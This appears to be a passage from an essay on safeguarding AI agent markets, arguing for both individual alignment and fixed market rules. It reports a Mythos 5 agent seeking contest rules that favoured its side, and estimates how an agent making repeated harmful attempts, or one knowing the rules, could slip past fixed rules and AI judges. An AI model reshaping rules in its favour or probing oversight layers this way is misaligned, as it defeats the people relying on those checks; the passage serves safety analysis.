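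Capable agents might also reshape the rules, as one Mythos 5 agent tried to do when it looked for contest measures that favoured its side. Agents with more money and influence could do the same with a market's fees or safety tests. If they gained the power to expel rivals, the safeguards would be worse than having none. This is the best argument for aligning individual models first, and aligned models could then help people design the market.

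However, "first" can mean before agents enter the market or before anyone develops market rules. Tomašev and colleagues already require every agent to be aligned before it enters the market, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether to develop the rules in the meantime. Waiting seems unwise because the cheapest alignment methods have most of their weaknesses in common, and Anthropic concludes from its experiments that coordination does not follow naturally from aligning individual agents. Spending caps and fixed rules do not depend on a model's judgement, so developers can use them now. Developers should rely less on AI judges and monitors until there is better evidence that the underlying models are aligned.

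Even fixed rules work much better against accidents than against an agent trying to get around them. In Yang's tests, 1.3% of harmful actions passed both the rules and an AI judge, but no agent was trying to find those actions. An agent that tried 50 different harmful actions at random would have about a 48% chance of getting at least one through, unless the market stopped it after its first failure. An agent that knew the rules could do better still by choosing an action that every layer misses, which would make the agent itself a common cause of failure. Alignment makes agents less likely to look for such actions, and no market rule can fully replace alignment.
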